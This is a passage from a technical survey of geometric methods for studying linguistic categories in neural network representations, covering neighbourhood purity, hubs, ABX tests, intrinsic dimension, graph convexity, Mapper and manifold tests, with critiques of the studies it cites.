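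| Input | Verbs | Purity | Nearest-neighbour F1 | Trained classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | seen | .789 | .788 | .817 |
| Full sentence | held out | .690 | .637 | .672 |
| Verb masked | seen | .638 | .505 | .746 |
| Verb masked | held out | .624 | .544 | .681 |

About 26% of the training examples were metaphorical, compared with about half of the test examples. Random neighbours would therefore give a purity of 0.26 for a metaphorical verb and 0.74 for a literal one, or about 0.50 on average. After correction for this baseline, purity is 0.58 for seen verbs and 0.38 for held-out verbs. A held-out verb has no neighbours with the same verb, so its score must come from similarities between different verbs or their contexts. Masking the verb lowers these scores to 0.28 and 0.25. Context alone therefore has some effect on which examples are neighbours, and the advantage of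 seen verbs depends on the verb itself.

With the verb masked, the trained classifier scores .681 on held-out verbs, slightly higher than with the full sentence, while the nearest-neighbour score falls to .544. Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude that context is enough for some local consistency, but that the model needs the verb's identity to separate the categories sharply. The rarity of metaphors in the training data could also explain part of the gap. If the label is set by a majority of the ten neighbours, random neighbours would produce a metaphorical label only about 2% of the time, so their F1 would be close to 0, not .5. For the trained classifier, counting each metaphorical example three times as much in training partly offset this imbalance.

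The study measures the effect of fine-tuning on the metaphor label. Its results for held-out verbs are good evidence that the resulting arrangement extends to new words, but they don't show that RoBERTa's neighbourhoods followed metaphor before fine-tuning.

### Hubs

Purity also relies on neighbours being a fair sample of the nearby words. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, can be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. The k-occurrence of a point x, N_k(x), is the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average over all points is always k, but a hub's k-occurrence can be many times higher. Without ties, a point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, but this limit is far larger in high dimensions.

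Hubs often arise because distances become nearly equal. If the entries of a vector are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, two random vectors in 300 dimensions are usually about 25 apart and almost never less than 20. The average squared distance from a point to the others is the total variance plus the point's squared distance from the mean. A point slightly closer to the mean is therefore slightly closer to almost every other point, and when all distances are similar, that small difference makes it a neighbour of many points it has little in common with.

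Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and compared the vectors of the passages' last tokens. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. In Pythia-6.9B, with Euclidean distance and one of the collections, 404 passages (0.8%) were hubs, and they filled about 15% of all places in the neighbour lists. The hubs were mostly unrelated in meaning to the passages near them.

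Such hubs distort purity in favour of their own category. Suppose a few nouns fill 10% of the places in everyone's lists, and the other 90% are random. A noun then has a purity of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37 by chance, not 0.30. For a verb, in a sample with 15% verbs, the chance level falls to 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135. A better baseline is the share of places in the lists that the category actually fills:

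chance level for category c = (sum of N_k(x) over all x in c) / (k × N)

This corrects the average, but a single mislabelled hub can still lower or raise hundreds of scores. Nielsen and colleagues recommend reducing hubs before any such comparison. In *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), which compares word vectors for descriptions of piano performances, hub reduction raised a measure similar to purity by about 20% for neighbourhoods of around eight.

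A simpler remedy is to scale all vectors to the same length, which ranks neighbours as cosine similarity does, but this works less well on real models than on artificial data. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) simulated normally distributed data and measured how much of the neighbour lists would have to change for every point to appear equally often. At the highest dimension, scaling reduced this share from 61% to 12%. In Pythia, scaling reduced the number of hubs from 404 to 156, but in OPT-6.7B, another of the five models, the number barely changed, from 181 to 180. Cosine similarity also has a weakness when a few dimensions dominate it.

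The number of hubs in the same collection also rose as Pythia trained, from none after 512 steps to 484 after 64,000. A change in purity during training may therefore reflect a change in the number of hubs. But not every hub is noise. When a model compares a context with its vocabulary to predict the next token, the hubs are common tokens such as *the* and the comma, which are often good guesses.

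### The ABX test

Researchers who study speech avoid some of these difficulties by comparing only three items at a time. In an ABX test, A and X belong to one category and B to another, and the trial succeeds if X is closer to A than to B:

ABX error = share of trials in which d(X, A) > d(X, B)

In an example from *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), A is *dig*, B is *dog* and X is *dig* spoken by someone else. A speech model produces a sequence of vectors for each recording, and the sequences may differ in length. Dynamic time warping aligns the sequences despite differences in pace and combines the distances between the aligned vectors. *GSLM2* (2026), for example, measures these distances with cosine distance.

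Every trial has one item from each category, so random distances give an error of 50% however common the categories are. The design can also control for irrelevant similarities. If A and B differ only in the middle sound, the surrounding sounds can't account for the result. If X comes from a different speaker than A and B, it can't match either of them merely because they share a voice. A shared voice is a confound in speech, as word identity is in text. *MauBERT* (2025) tests sounds within the same context and across contexts, and with one speaker or two.

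The ABX test can give a very different result from a probe. In the noun–verb example with one clean axis and 99 noisy ones, the ABX error would be about 45%, even though a linear classifier would make no errors.

Speech models can show a similar contrast. *SpidR* (2025) compared many English speech models by their ABX scores, using the best layer of each. Whisper, a model trained to transcribe and translate speech, scored poorly. Since Whisper can transcribe speech, its encoder must carry a good deal of phonetic information, but that information evidently has a limited effect on the distances between representations. *SpidR* suggests that learning several tasks at once makes phonetic information less prominent.

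The units ABX compares limit its precision. Mimi, a system that compresses speech into tokens, represents 80 milliseconds at a time. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) points out that a token for one speech sound will also contain parts of its neighbours, so the ABX score can't isolate that sound.

### Intrinsic dimension

Purity and ABX depend on which points are close. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of independent directions in which the points around a given point vary, regardless of their categories. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, for example, but its surface has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

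One way to estimate it is to count neighbours at two distances. If points are evenly spread, halving the radius around a point leaves about half of its neighbours on a line, a quarter on a surface and an eighth in a solid. In general, if n_B neighbours lie within radius r and n_A of them within the smaller radius τr, then

n_A / n_B ≈ τᵈ, so d ≈ log(n_A / n_B) / log τ

With 40 neighbours in the larger ball and 10 in a ball of half the radius, d is log(1/4) / log(1/2) = 2.

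Another method uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point, at distances r_1 and r_2. Under the same assumption, the average of log(r_2 / r_1) is 1/d, so an average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and 0.05 gives 20. In practice, researchers often fit a line to the sorted ratios and take its slope as the dimension, as *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes. A third method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th.

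In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that more complex constructions had a higher intrinsic dimension in six language models. Among other contrasts, they compared clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence with clauses added at its end.

Comparisons of intrinsic dimension between parts of speech are less reliable, because repeated words affect the estimate. In Qwen3-8B, Osman and colleagues first found a much higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions at nearly every layer. But the noun sample had more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition sample had about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

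The two comparisons measured different things. In the first, a noun had about four occurrences on average, so most of its 128 neighbours had to be other nouns, and the estimate described the spread of the whole class. A preposition had more than 200 occurrences on average, so its neighbours could all be occurrences of the same word. In the matched samples, this was possible for nouns as well as prepositions, and the estimates described how much a single word's vector varies with its context. Osman and colleagues show that the change begins when k equals the number of occurrences per word, and confirmed this in eight models.

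Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension of a dataset can't increase from one layer to the next if no layer stretches distances by more than some fixed factor, a condition that most networks meet. Yet estimates usually rise in the early layers, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. The proof applies less directly to the vectors of single tokens, because attention adds information from other tokens at every layer. It is still safer to treat an estimate as a summary of distances between neighbours than as a count of the factors a model uses.

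### Information imbalance

Two layers can have the same intrinsic dimension even if every word has different neighbours in each. Information imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced, detects such changes. To compare layers A and B of a model,

1. find each token's nearest neighbour in layer A;
2. rank all the other tokens by their distance from the first token in layer B, and note the rank of that neighbour;
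3. average these ranks over all N tokens and divide by N/2.

The result, Δ(A → B), is 2/N if every token's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest in B, and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an average rank of 50 gives 50/500 = 0.1.

The measure depends on direction. Suppose layer A arranges words by both topic and part of speech, and layer B by topic alone. Words that are close in A will also be close in B, so Δ(A → B) is low. But words that are close in B may be different parts of speech and lie far apart in A, so Δ(B → A) is higher.

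### Function words and content words

Vallisa and colleagues applied both measures to two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large, and two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. Within each document, they averaged the measures separately for each part of speech. Neighbours could have any tag, so the information imbalance would reflect a change in a determiner's nearest neighbour from another determiner to a noun.

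The main finding is that function words (determiners, pronouns and adpositions) expand into more dimensions and contract again at earlier layers than content words do. The pattern is clearest in ModernBERT, where the estimate for function words plateaus in the middle layers before content words peak. In Gemma, function words peak at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, before nouns and adjectives, but verbs and adverbs follow the same pattern as function words. In Llama, adpositions peak first, at layer 4, but determiners and pronouns have another peak as late as layer 19. BigBird is an exception, because its determiners and pronouns decline through the first half of the network and then peak with the other classes at layer 13. The finding is therefore a tendency in these four models, and the difference in repetition between the two classes may contribute to it.

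Function words also kept more of their first-layer neighbours than other words did in the encoders, but fewer in the decoders. Vallisa and colleagues relate this to the direction of attention. In the phrase *in the barn*, an encoder can connect *in* with *barn* from the first layer, whereas a decoder can connect them only once it has processed *barn*. This explanation is incomplete, because a decoder's vector for *in* cannot draw on *barn* at any layer. The two words can become neighbours only if the vector for *barn* moves closer to the vector for *in*, or if the vector for *in* encodes a prediction of the noun based on the preceding words.

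A further experiment suggests that, in the encoders, these changes add information about the topic of the surrounding text to function words such as *the* and *of*. Vallisa and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the medical specialty of 928 research abstracts from the average vector of either their content words or their function words. Content words worked well from the earliest layers. Function words started much lower but nearly caught up around layer 19, at about the depth where their neighbourhoods changed.

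### A probe with geometric inputs

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether a word's class can be predicted from geometry alone. For each of 10,000 tokens, they recorded the local intrinsic dimension at every layer and the rank of its nearest neighbour in the first and last layers. They gave only these numbers to a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

| Features from all four models | Accuracy, function or content word | F1, function or content word | Accuracy, seven parts of speech |
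|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension and information imbalance | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.529 |
| Intrinsic dimension only | 0.850 | 0.793 | 0.486 |
| Information imbalance only | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.424 |
| Both, with each token's features shuffled | 0.593 | 0.389 | 0.171 |

The paper's text reports 0.878 as the F1 score, but its table shows that it is the accuracy. Accuracy was between 0.799 and 0.814 with features from a single model. The reported precision and recall imply that the larger class had about 63% of the tokens, so always guessing that class would be more accurate than the shuffled control.

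This experiment also decodes categories, but its probe receives a description of a vector's surroundings instead of the vector's coordinates. Its success shows that the geometry around function words differs from that around content words, which no accuracy computed from coordinates could establish. It doesn't show that function words are close to one another. If every determiner were next to its noun and far from all other determiners, purity for determiners would be 0, though the classifier could still recognise every one from a distinctive pattern of distances.

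Repetition could also explain part of the accuracy. Occurrences of the same word tend to lie close together, so the distances around a token partly reflect how often its word recurs. *The* may occur dozens of times in a document, while most nouns occur only a few times. The classifier receives no vectors, and Vallisa and colleagues argue that it has no access to the identity of the words, but it could still use this difference in frequency to separate function words from content words without any other grammatical information. Matching the two classes for occurrences per word, as Osman and colleagues did for nouns and prepositions, would show how much of the 0.878 depends on repetition.

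## Connected and convex regions

Neighbourhood purity is a local measure, so it can be perfect even when a category is split into several disconnected groups. Distinguishing a single region of nouns from 50 tight clusters scattered among the verbs requires following chains of neighbours.

### Components and gaps

Suppose six nouns lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 14, 15 and 18, and two verbs lie at 7 and 8. Linking each word to its nearest neighbour gives five links: 0–1, 1–3, 7–8, 14–15 and 15–18. Every word's nearest neighbour shares its category, so purity is perfect. But the graph has three connected components, which are groups of points with a path between any two members and no links to other points. One component contains the verbs, and the nouns are split between the other two.

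The number of components depends on k. With k = 2, both verbs also link to the noun at 3, so they join the left-hand nouns in one component. The right-hand nouns remain separate.

Instead of fixing k, one can link all words within a certain distance of each other and raise that distance from zero:

| Distance threshold | Components, nouns only | Components, all words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
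| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

Zero-dimensional persistent homology records these mergers. It tracks separate pieces, while higher-dimensional versions track loops and cavities. The nouns alone form two components at every threshold from 3 up to 11, and this long interval is evidence of two well-separated groups. When the verbs are included, the two noun groups join at 6, but only through the verbs.

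A few words can change this record. For example, adding one noun at 8.5 would halve the threshold at which the last groups of nouns merge, from 11 to 5.5. Larger samples also tend to have smaller gaps between words, so thresholds from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable.

*Topology Applied to Machine Learning* describes experiments by Naitzat and colleagues in which the topology of the data became simpler from layer to layer as neural networks classified their input. Those networks had learned to separate the classes in question, but a language model trained only to predict words is not trained to bring all the nouns together.

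### Gärdenfors's thesis

A connected region can have any shape. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a stricter condition, convexity, for the concepts people use. His theory places objects in a conceptual space, where the distance between two objects corresponds to how dissimilar people judge them to be. He holds that natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have words for and that people learn without much instruction, occupy convex regions of this space. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) summarise his arguments in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* before testing the idea on neural networks.

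One argument for convex regions is that if two shades are both red, we expect every shade between them to be red as well. A convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points, so someone who has learned that two shades are red can classify all the intermediate ones without having seen them.

The other argument is about learning from few examples. Suppose a learner remembers one typical example, or prototype, of each concept and assigns every new object to the nearest prototype. The boundary between two concepts is then the flat set of points equally far from both prototypes. Each concept's region contains the points on its prototype's side of every such boundary, so it is convex. Combining concepts with "and" also preserves convexity, because the overlap of two convex regions is convex, but combining them with "or" may not preserve it.

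An objection to the prototype argument is that it treats all concepts as equally broad. Suppose concept A has its prototype at 0 and its members vary widely, while concept B has its prototype at 3 and its members are very similar. A sensible learner might divide each distance by the concept's typical spread, say 2 for A and 0.5 for B. An object at 5 has a scaled distance of 2.5 from A and 4 from B, so it belongs to A, as does an object at 1. But an object at 3, which lies between them, belongs to B, so A's region is not convex even though the learner used prototypes.

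Choosing other dimensions for the space could restore convexity, but if that choice depends on the concepts, the thesis becomes hard to refute. This problem doesn't arise for a language model, because its vectors are fixed before anyone chooses a category. However, a point between two word vectors may not correspond to any word, and it is unclear what should lie between *bat* and *barn*, or why it should be a noun.

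### Graph convexity

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in two ways. For the first, Euclidean convexity, they took the vectors of two members of a class at some layer, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line segment between them, and ran each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of these points that the network assigned to that class.

Graph convexity uses paths through real points, which avoids the need for invented ones. Tětková and colleagues link each point to its ten nearest neighbours and set the length of each link to the distance between its two points. For pairs of points in the same class, they find the path with the shortest total length and compute the share of its intermediate points that belong to that class.

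Take four points in a chain, each linked only to the next, with categories A, A, B, A:

| Pair | Points between them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | none | 1 |
| 2nd and 4th | B | 0 |
| 1st and 4th | A, B | 1/2 |

The average is 0.5. Category A is not convex in the strict sense, because two of its three shortest paths pass through B.

The result depends on two conventions. Tětková and colleagues leave out the endpoints and give directly linked pairs a score of 1. If they counted the endpoints, the three scores would be 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average would be 0.81. If they instead left out directly linked pairs, the average would be 0.25. They also give a score of 0 to pairs with no path between them. *Convexity Based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen, 2024) uses the same conventions. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment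 in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024), a related study of images, describes the score as a share of the points along the path and doesn't mention the endpoints.

Stretching one axis can change graph convexity, because it can change which points are neighbours. It does not change Euclidean convexity or the best accuracy a linear probe can reach.

### Convexity in five kinds of data

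Tětková and colleagues tested five models trained without human labels, then fine-tuned them to recognise the classes below. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, according to *Peeking inside AI brains*, which Jensen (2025) wrote for the Technical University of Denmark, where the work was done.

| Data | Model | Classes | Graph convexity, random labels | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
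|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | a 21-layer convolutional network | 4 | 25.05% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9.15% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Online posts | RoBERTa-base | 20 | 5.13% | 60% | 69% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 12.74% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

With random labels, graph convexity is close to 1 divided by the number of classes. Scores with the real labels were significantly higher in all five cases, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. In the model of spoken digits, both kinds of convexity generally increased from layer to layer.

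The text experiment used posts on 20 topics. Before fine-tuning, graph convexity was roughly constant across RoBERTa's layers, while Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half. The two scores were unrelated across topics. Tětková and colleagues attribute this to topics whose posts form several disconnected groups, which lowers graph convexity but not necessarily Euclidean convexity. Fine-tuning raised both scores, but graph convexity stayed below 100% even in the last layer. The researchers attribute the shortfall to posts on closely related topics lying close together, which means the shortest path between two posts on one topic can pass through posts on another.

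These results are weaker evidence about the topics themselves than they appear, because the study measures the convexity of the classes a classifier predicts, not of the annotators' labels. Before fine-tuning, the predictions come from a linear classifier trained on the last layer. For such a classifier, the difference between two classes' scores changes at a constant rate along any line segment. A class that scores highest at both ends therefore scores highest everywhere in between, so Euclidean convexity in the last layer is 100% by construction. Graph convexity isn't guaranteed in this way, but it is also measured on the classifier's predictions, which for text matched the true topic only 60% of the time.

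Tětková and colleagues also asked whether a class with a more convex region before fine-tuning is easier to recognise afterwards. They describe the association as strong, but the correlation is 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity, so either measure alone would account for about 5% of the variation between classes. The correlation probably describes photographs more than text, because photographs supply 1,000 of the 1,042 classes and margins this narrow would normally require a sample of about that size. Some classes may also be inherently easier, which could make their regions more convex and the classes easier to learn. Jensen's summary that more convex regions lead to better learning is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

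The image study by Dorszewski and colleagues tested the connection with human concepts more directly. It measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories of objects, and used existing data in which people had picked the odd one out of three images. A model agrees with a person if the two images it places closest together are the two that the person kept. Chance agreement is about 33%, and people agree with one another 67% of the time. The last layers of three models gave these results:

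| Model | Convexity before fine-tuning | After | Agreement with people before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| BEiT-base | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| data2vec-base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.8% |

In data2vec, categories became much more convex while agreement with people fell to chance. So convex regions don't show that a model has the kind of space Gärdenfors's thesis is about, one that arranges objects by similarity as people do.

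### Words, speakers and speech sounds

The speech study by Dorszewski and colleagues comes closer to linguistic categories and uses the true labels. They measured graph convexity in seven speech models with 12 or 24 layers, using recordings of single words. The classes were 35 words, 388 speakers, and 17 phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another).

Words became more convex from layer to layer in every model type except wav2vec 2.0, where they became more convex up to layer 8 and then returned to their early level. Speakers generally became less convex with depth. Phonemes changed little and scored lower than words or speakers throughout, although their random baseline was the highest of the three, at 1/17 or about 6%. So these models kept recordings of the same word together much more than recordings of the same sound. The phonemes also came from only 35 words, so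 two examples of a sound often had the same surrounding sounds. Even the low phoneme scores may therefore partly reflect word identity.

Fine-tuning the models to recognise words raised the convexity of words close to 1 in the later layers. It also made phonemes more convex and speakers much less so. Fine-tuning them to recognise speakers had the opposite effects. Convexity was also lower in the one model that learned the speaker task poorly (69.64% accuracy). Since the study measured convexity using the true labels, these changes are good evidence that training can reorganise the representations of the same recordings around a different category.

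Dorszewski and colleagues then used convexity to shorten the models. They deleted every layer after the one where the relevant classes stopped becoming noticeably more convex, and fine-tuned the rest. For the word task, this left 8 of 12 layers or 15 of 24, and accuracy fell by only about 0.25% on average. For the speaker task, it left just 2 or 4 layers, and accuracy rose by 1.2% on average, excluding the model that had learned the task poorly. Convexity was useful for choosing where to cut, but the experiment did not test whether using an ordinary probe would have led to the same choice. Accuracy on the word task also depended little on the number of layers, since the 12-layer models still scored above 92% with two layers.

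### What the sample does to the score

Repeated words can make graph convexity very low even when purity is 100%. Suppose a text sample contains 100 nouns, each occurring 50 times, and the ten nearest neighbours of every occurrence in the sample are other occurrences of the same word. Purity is 100%, but no path connects occurrences of different nouns. Each noun occurrence can reach at most 49 of the other 4,999, so graph convexity is at most about 1%. If the experimenter skipped unconnected pairs instead of scoring them 0, graph convexity would be 100%.

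The lexical identity confound raises purity but can lower graph convexity. A low convexity score may mean that nouns lie among verbs, or that each noun forms its own cluster, unconnected to the other nouns. Reporting the share of unconnected pairs separately would distinguish the two cases.

The choice of k matters for the same reason. With k = 50, at least one neighbour of each occurrence must be a different word, and the islands begin to join. Tětková and colleagues found negligible differences between k = 3, 5, 10 and 20, but they tested only 5,000 photographs from 100 classes, using a fine-tuned model. Their result is weak evidence that k makes little difference for a text in which some words occur thousands of times.

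They also tried linking all points within a fixed distance, but this produced mostly disconnected graphs and biased the scores towards zero. A distance that suits dense areas leaves points in sparse areas with few or no neighbours. Skipping the unconnected pairs brought the scores close to those from the nearest-neighbour graph.

A very large k makes any category look convex. If every point links to every other, all pairs are directly linked and score 1. The same thing happens to a lesser extent in small samples. If s is the share of pairs with a direct link and p is a category's share of the points, random labels in a connected graph give approximately

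baseline = s + (1 − s) × p

With 101 points and k = 10, each point links to at least 10 of the other 100, so the share of other points it links to, s, is at least 0.10. For ten equally common categories, the baseline is at least 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, almost twice the expected 1/10. With 50,000 photographs, s is 0.02–0.04%, which explains why the measured baseline is 0.13% rather than 0.10%.

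The baseline is close to p in large samples, so raw scores, like purity scores, are not comparable between common and rare categories. Shortest paths can also concentrate on hubs, although Tětková and colleagues found only mild hubness in most of their data and did not correct for it.

### Mapper

Graph convexity reduces a whole layer to one number. Mapper, an algorithm that Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, instead draws a simplified graph of how the points connect. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, set out its steps:

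1. A function called a lens gives each point one number, or a few. It might be the point's position along the direction of greatest variance.
2. Overlapping intervals cover the range of these numbers.
3. Within each interval, a clustering algorithm groups the points by their distances in the original space.
4. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes have a link if they share a point.

Suppose the points form a letter Y, and the lens is height. An interval across the stem contains one cluster, and an interval across the arms contains two. Points in the overlaps between intervals link each cluster to the next one up, so the graph also branches like a Y. The heights alone would not show the branching, because both arms cover the same range.

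Archit Rathore and colleagues applied Mapper to word vectors in TopoBERT (2023). According to Rair and colleagues, TopoBERT tracked how fine-tuning rearranged the words and their semantic relationships at different stages of training.

Rair and colleagues applied Mapper to tweets that five annotators had each labelled as offensive or not. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the majority labels and took the vector of the special token at the start of each test tweet. They used six lenses, including two random directions, with 40 intervals and an overlap of 30%.

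For each connected component of the graph, they computed component purity, the share of its tweets that have its most common label. A tweet counts more than once if it belongs to several nodes. They did this with the annotators' majority labels and again with the model's predictions:

| Annotators in agreement | Test tweets | Model accuracy | Components at least 90% pure, annotators' labels | Components at least 90% pure, predictions |
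|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 909 | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

Rair and colleagues conclude that the model imposes confident, uniform decisions on whole regions, even where people disagree. The difference between the last two columns is real but partly a consequence of the method, because the model computes its prediction from the same vector that Mapper uses, so tweets with similar vectors usually get the same prediction. If almost every component has a uniform prediction and the predictions are often wrong, the annotators' labels within components must be mixed.

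The clustering step also discards points it treats as noise. After fine-tuning, this removed up to 27% of the tweets, depending on the lens. Rair and colleagues suggest that many of these tweets were ambiguous or near a boundary, and leaving out such tweets raises purity. Very small components can also be pure by chance, since two tweets with random labels agree about half the time.

The paper warns that Mapper is highly sensitive to the lens, the intervals and the clustering method, and advises treating Mapper's results as comparisons rather than fixed facts about the space. In the paper's experiments, for tweets on which four annotators agreed, the share of components that were pure by annotators' labels was 33.3% with one lens and 79.2% with a random direction as the lens. The graph fragmented with more than 50 intervals or with small overlaps. Fewer than 30 intervals merged distinct regions,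 and overlaps above 50% created spurious links.

Rair and colleagues say that the pattern held in five other models. Their table supports this better than it supports their claim that purity for predictions was nearly perfect in those models. In BERT-base, between 54.2% and 68.6% of components were pure by prediction.

They also describe the fine-tuned classes as non-convex because each occupies several separate components. This does not follow, because a class can have several components and still lie entirely on one side of a flat boundary, like the category that occupied two corners of a triangle. The choice of intervals may also account for some of the separation.

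### Token embeddings and smooth surfaces

Tětková and colleagues justify using shortest paths in a graph as approximations to the shortest curves on an underlying smooth surface, or manifold, but the vectors may not lie on one. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this for token embeddings, the starting vectors that a model looks up before any layer adds context.

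Their test counts the tokens within a radius r of a given token, as some estimates of intrinsic dimension do. If the tokens lie on a smooth surface, and r is small enough that the surface is nearly flat within it, plotting the log of this count against the log of r should give a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against a smooth surface around that token. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a looser structure, called a fibre bundle, in which the slope may decrease as r grows but not increase.

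| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

About one token in 1,000 fails, which is roughly what chance would produce at a significance level of 0.001 without a correction for testing so many tokens. Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for this, and the smallest in each model is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would be unlikely by chance even without the correction. A single real failure rules out a smooth, gently curved surface for the whole vocabulary. Passing the test doesn't show that the space is smooth around a token. Three of the four models, all but Pythia, also had tokens that failed the fibre bundle test.

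A failed manifold test does not show what the structure is instead. Robinson and colleagues estimated the permitted radius by inspecting plots, so the surface might be smooth but bend more sharply than they assumed. Uneven density could also bend the line, for example if a token has many related tokens close together on one side and few neighbours on the other.

Some of the irregular tokens in the fibre bundle test are words with several uses, such as *affect* and *monitor*, which can each be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause irregularities. Many other irregular tokens are word fragments, so the connection with grammar is tentative.

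Some tokens also have almost no neighbours. Robinson and colleagues treat them as theoretically isolated, meaning infinitely far from all other tokens along the surface. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) found traces of such tokens in a model's output. The researchers prompted Llemma-7B with each of its 32,016 tokens and built new coordinates from the probabilities of its responses. Tokens with very few neighbours in the original space also had unusually low dimension in the new one.

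These findings weaken the interpretation of graph convexity more than the score itself. One can compute shortest paths between any finite set of points, whether or not they lie on a surface. But the proofs that such paths approach the shortest curves along a surface assume that the surface is smooth and that the density of points is never too high or too low. Without those conditions, a high score still means that paths between nouns mostly pass through nouns, but it does not establish that the nouns fill a convex region of a curved surface or that meaning changes gradually along such a path. Robinson and colleagues warn that distances along the surface can be unstable and may not correspond to differences in meaning.

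Robinson and colleagues' test does not cover contextual vectors. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities among the token embeddings persist into a model's output. Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions even when the higher dimension estimates from smaller radii are used. But the theorem concerns typical transformers and sequences of output tokens, so it does not show where irregularities would appear among the middle-layer vectors used in most studies of linguistic categories.

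## Which distance, and in which subspace

Neighbourhood purity, graph convexity and intrinsic dimension all depend on distances between whole vectors. Those distances may be only weakly related to what a model computes from the vectors.

### The case against whole-space distances

The strongest objection to whole-space tests has four steps:

1. The next layer's attention and feed-forward network multiply a word's vector by tables of learned weights before doing anything else with it.
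2. Such a table can amplify some directions of the space and cancel others.
3. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give every direction the same weight.
4. A category can therefore be cleanly arranged in the few directions the next layer uses, while overall distances hardly reflect it.

The second step holds for every attention head in BERT-base. A head turns a vector of 768 numbers into a key of 64, so its table of weights maps at least 704 independent directions to zero. Two words whose vectors differ only along those directions have identical keys, even if they are far apart in the full space.

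A more radical version of the objection holds that the distances are arbitrary. Take any invertible table M, replace every vector h by Mh, and replace the next layer's weights W by WM⁻¹. Then

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

The next layer computes with the same numbers as before, so the model behaves identically. But the squared distance between two words has changed from |h_i − h_j|² to |M(h_i − h_j)|², so a word's nearest neighbours can be different.

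Normalisation limits this argument. Many current decoders divide a vector by a measure of its length before each layer uses it. For example, two words at (3, 4) and (0, 5) both have length 5, so dividing by length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If M stretches the first axis by ten, the first word moves to (30, 4), which has length about 30.3. Dividing by length and then undoing the stretch gives (0.099, 0.132), about a sixth of the original result, while the second word's result is unchanged. No fixed adjustment to the next weights can correct this, because the error differs from word to word.

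This kind of normalisation still allows rotating the space or multiplying every vector by the same number, but neither changes which words are neighbours. BERT's version also subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which further restricts the choice of coordinates. The radical argument therefore fails for the vectors passed from layer to layer, which are the ones most studies measure. It still works where no normalisation intervenes, as with the value vectors inside an attention head. The four-step objection doesn't depend on the radical argument, because a layer can give more weight to a few directions whether or not other coordinates were possible.

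### The reply

Looking only at the directions that matter raises a different problem:

1. A space with hundreds of dimensions has infinitely many subspaces, so the experimenter has to choose one.
2. An experimenter who uses the category labels to choose is training a probe.
3. Whenever a linear probe separates two categories, they also form separate groups along one direction, the one given by the probe's weights.
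4. Separate groups in a subspace chosen in this way therefore add nothing to the probe's score.

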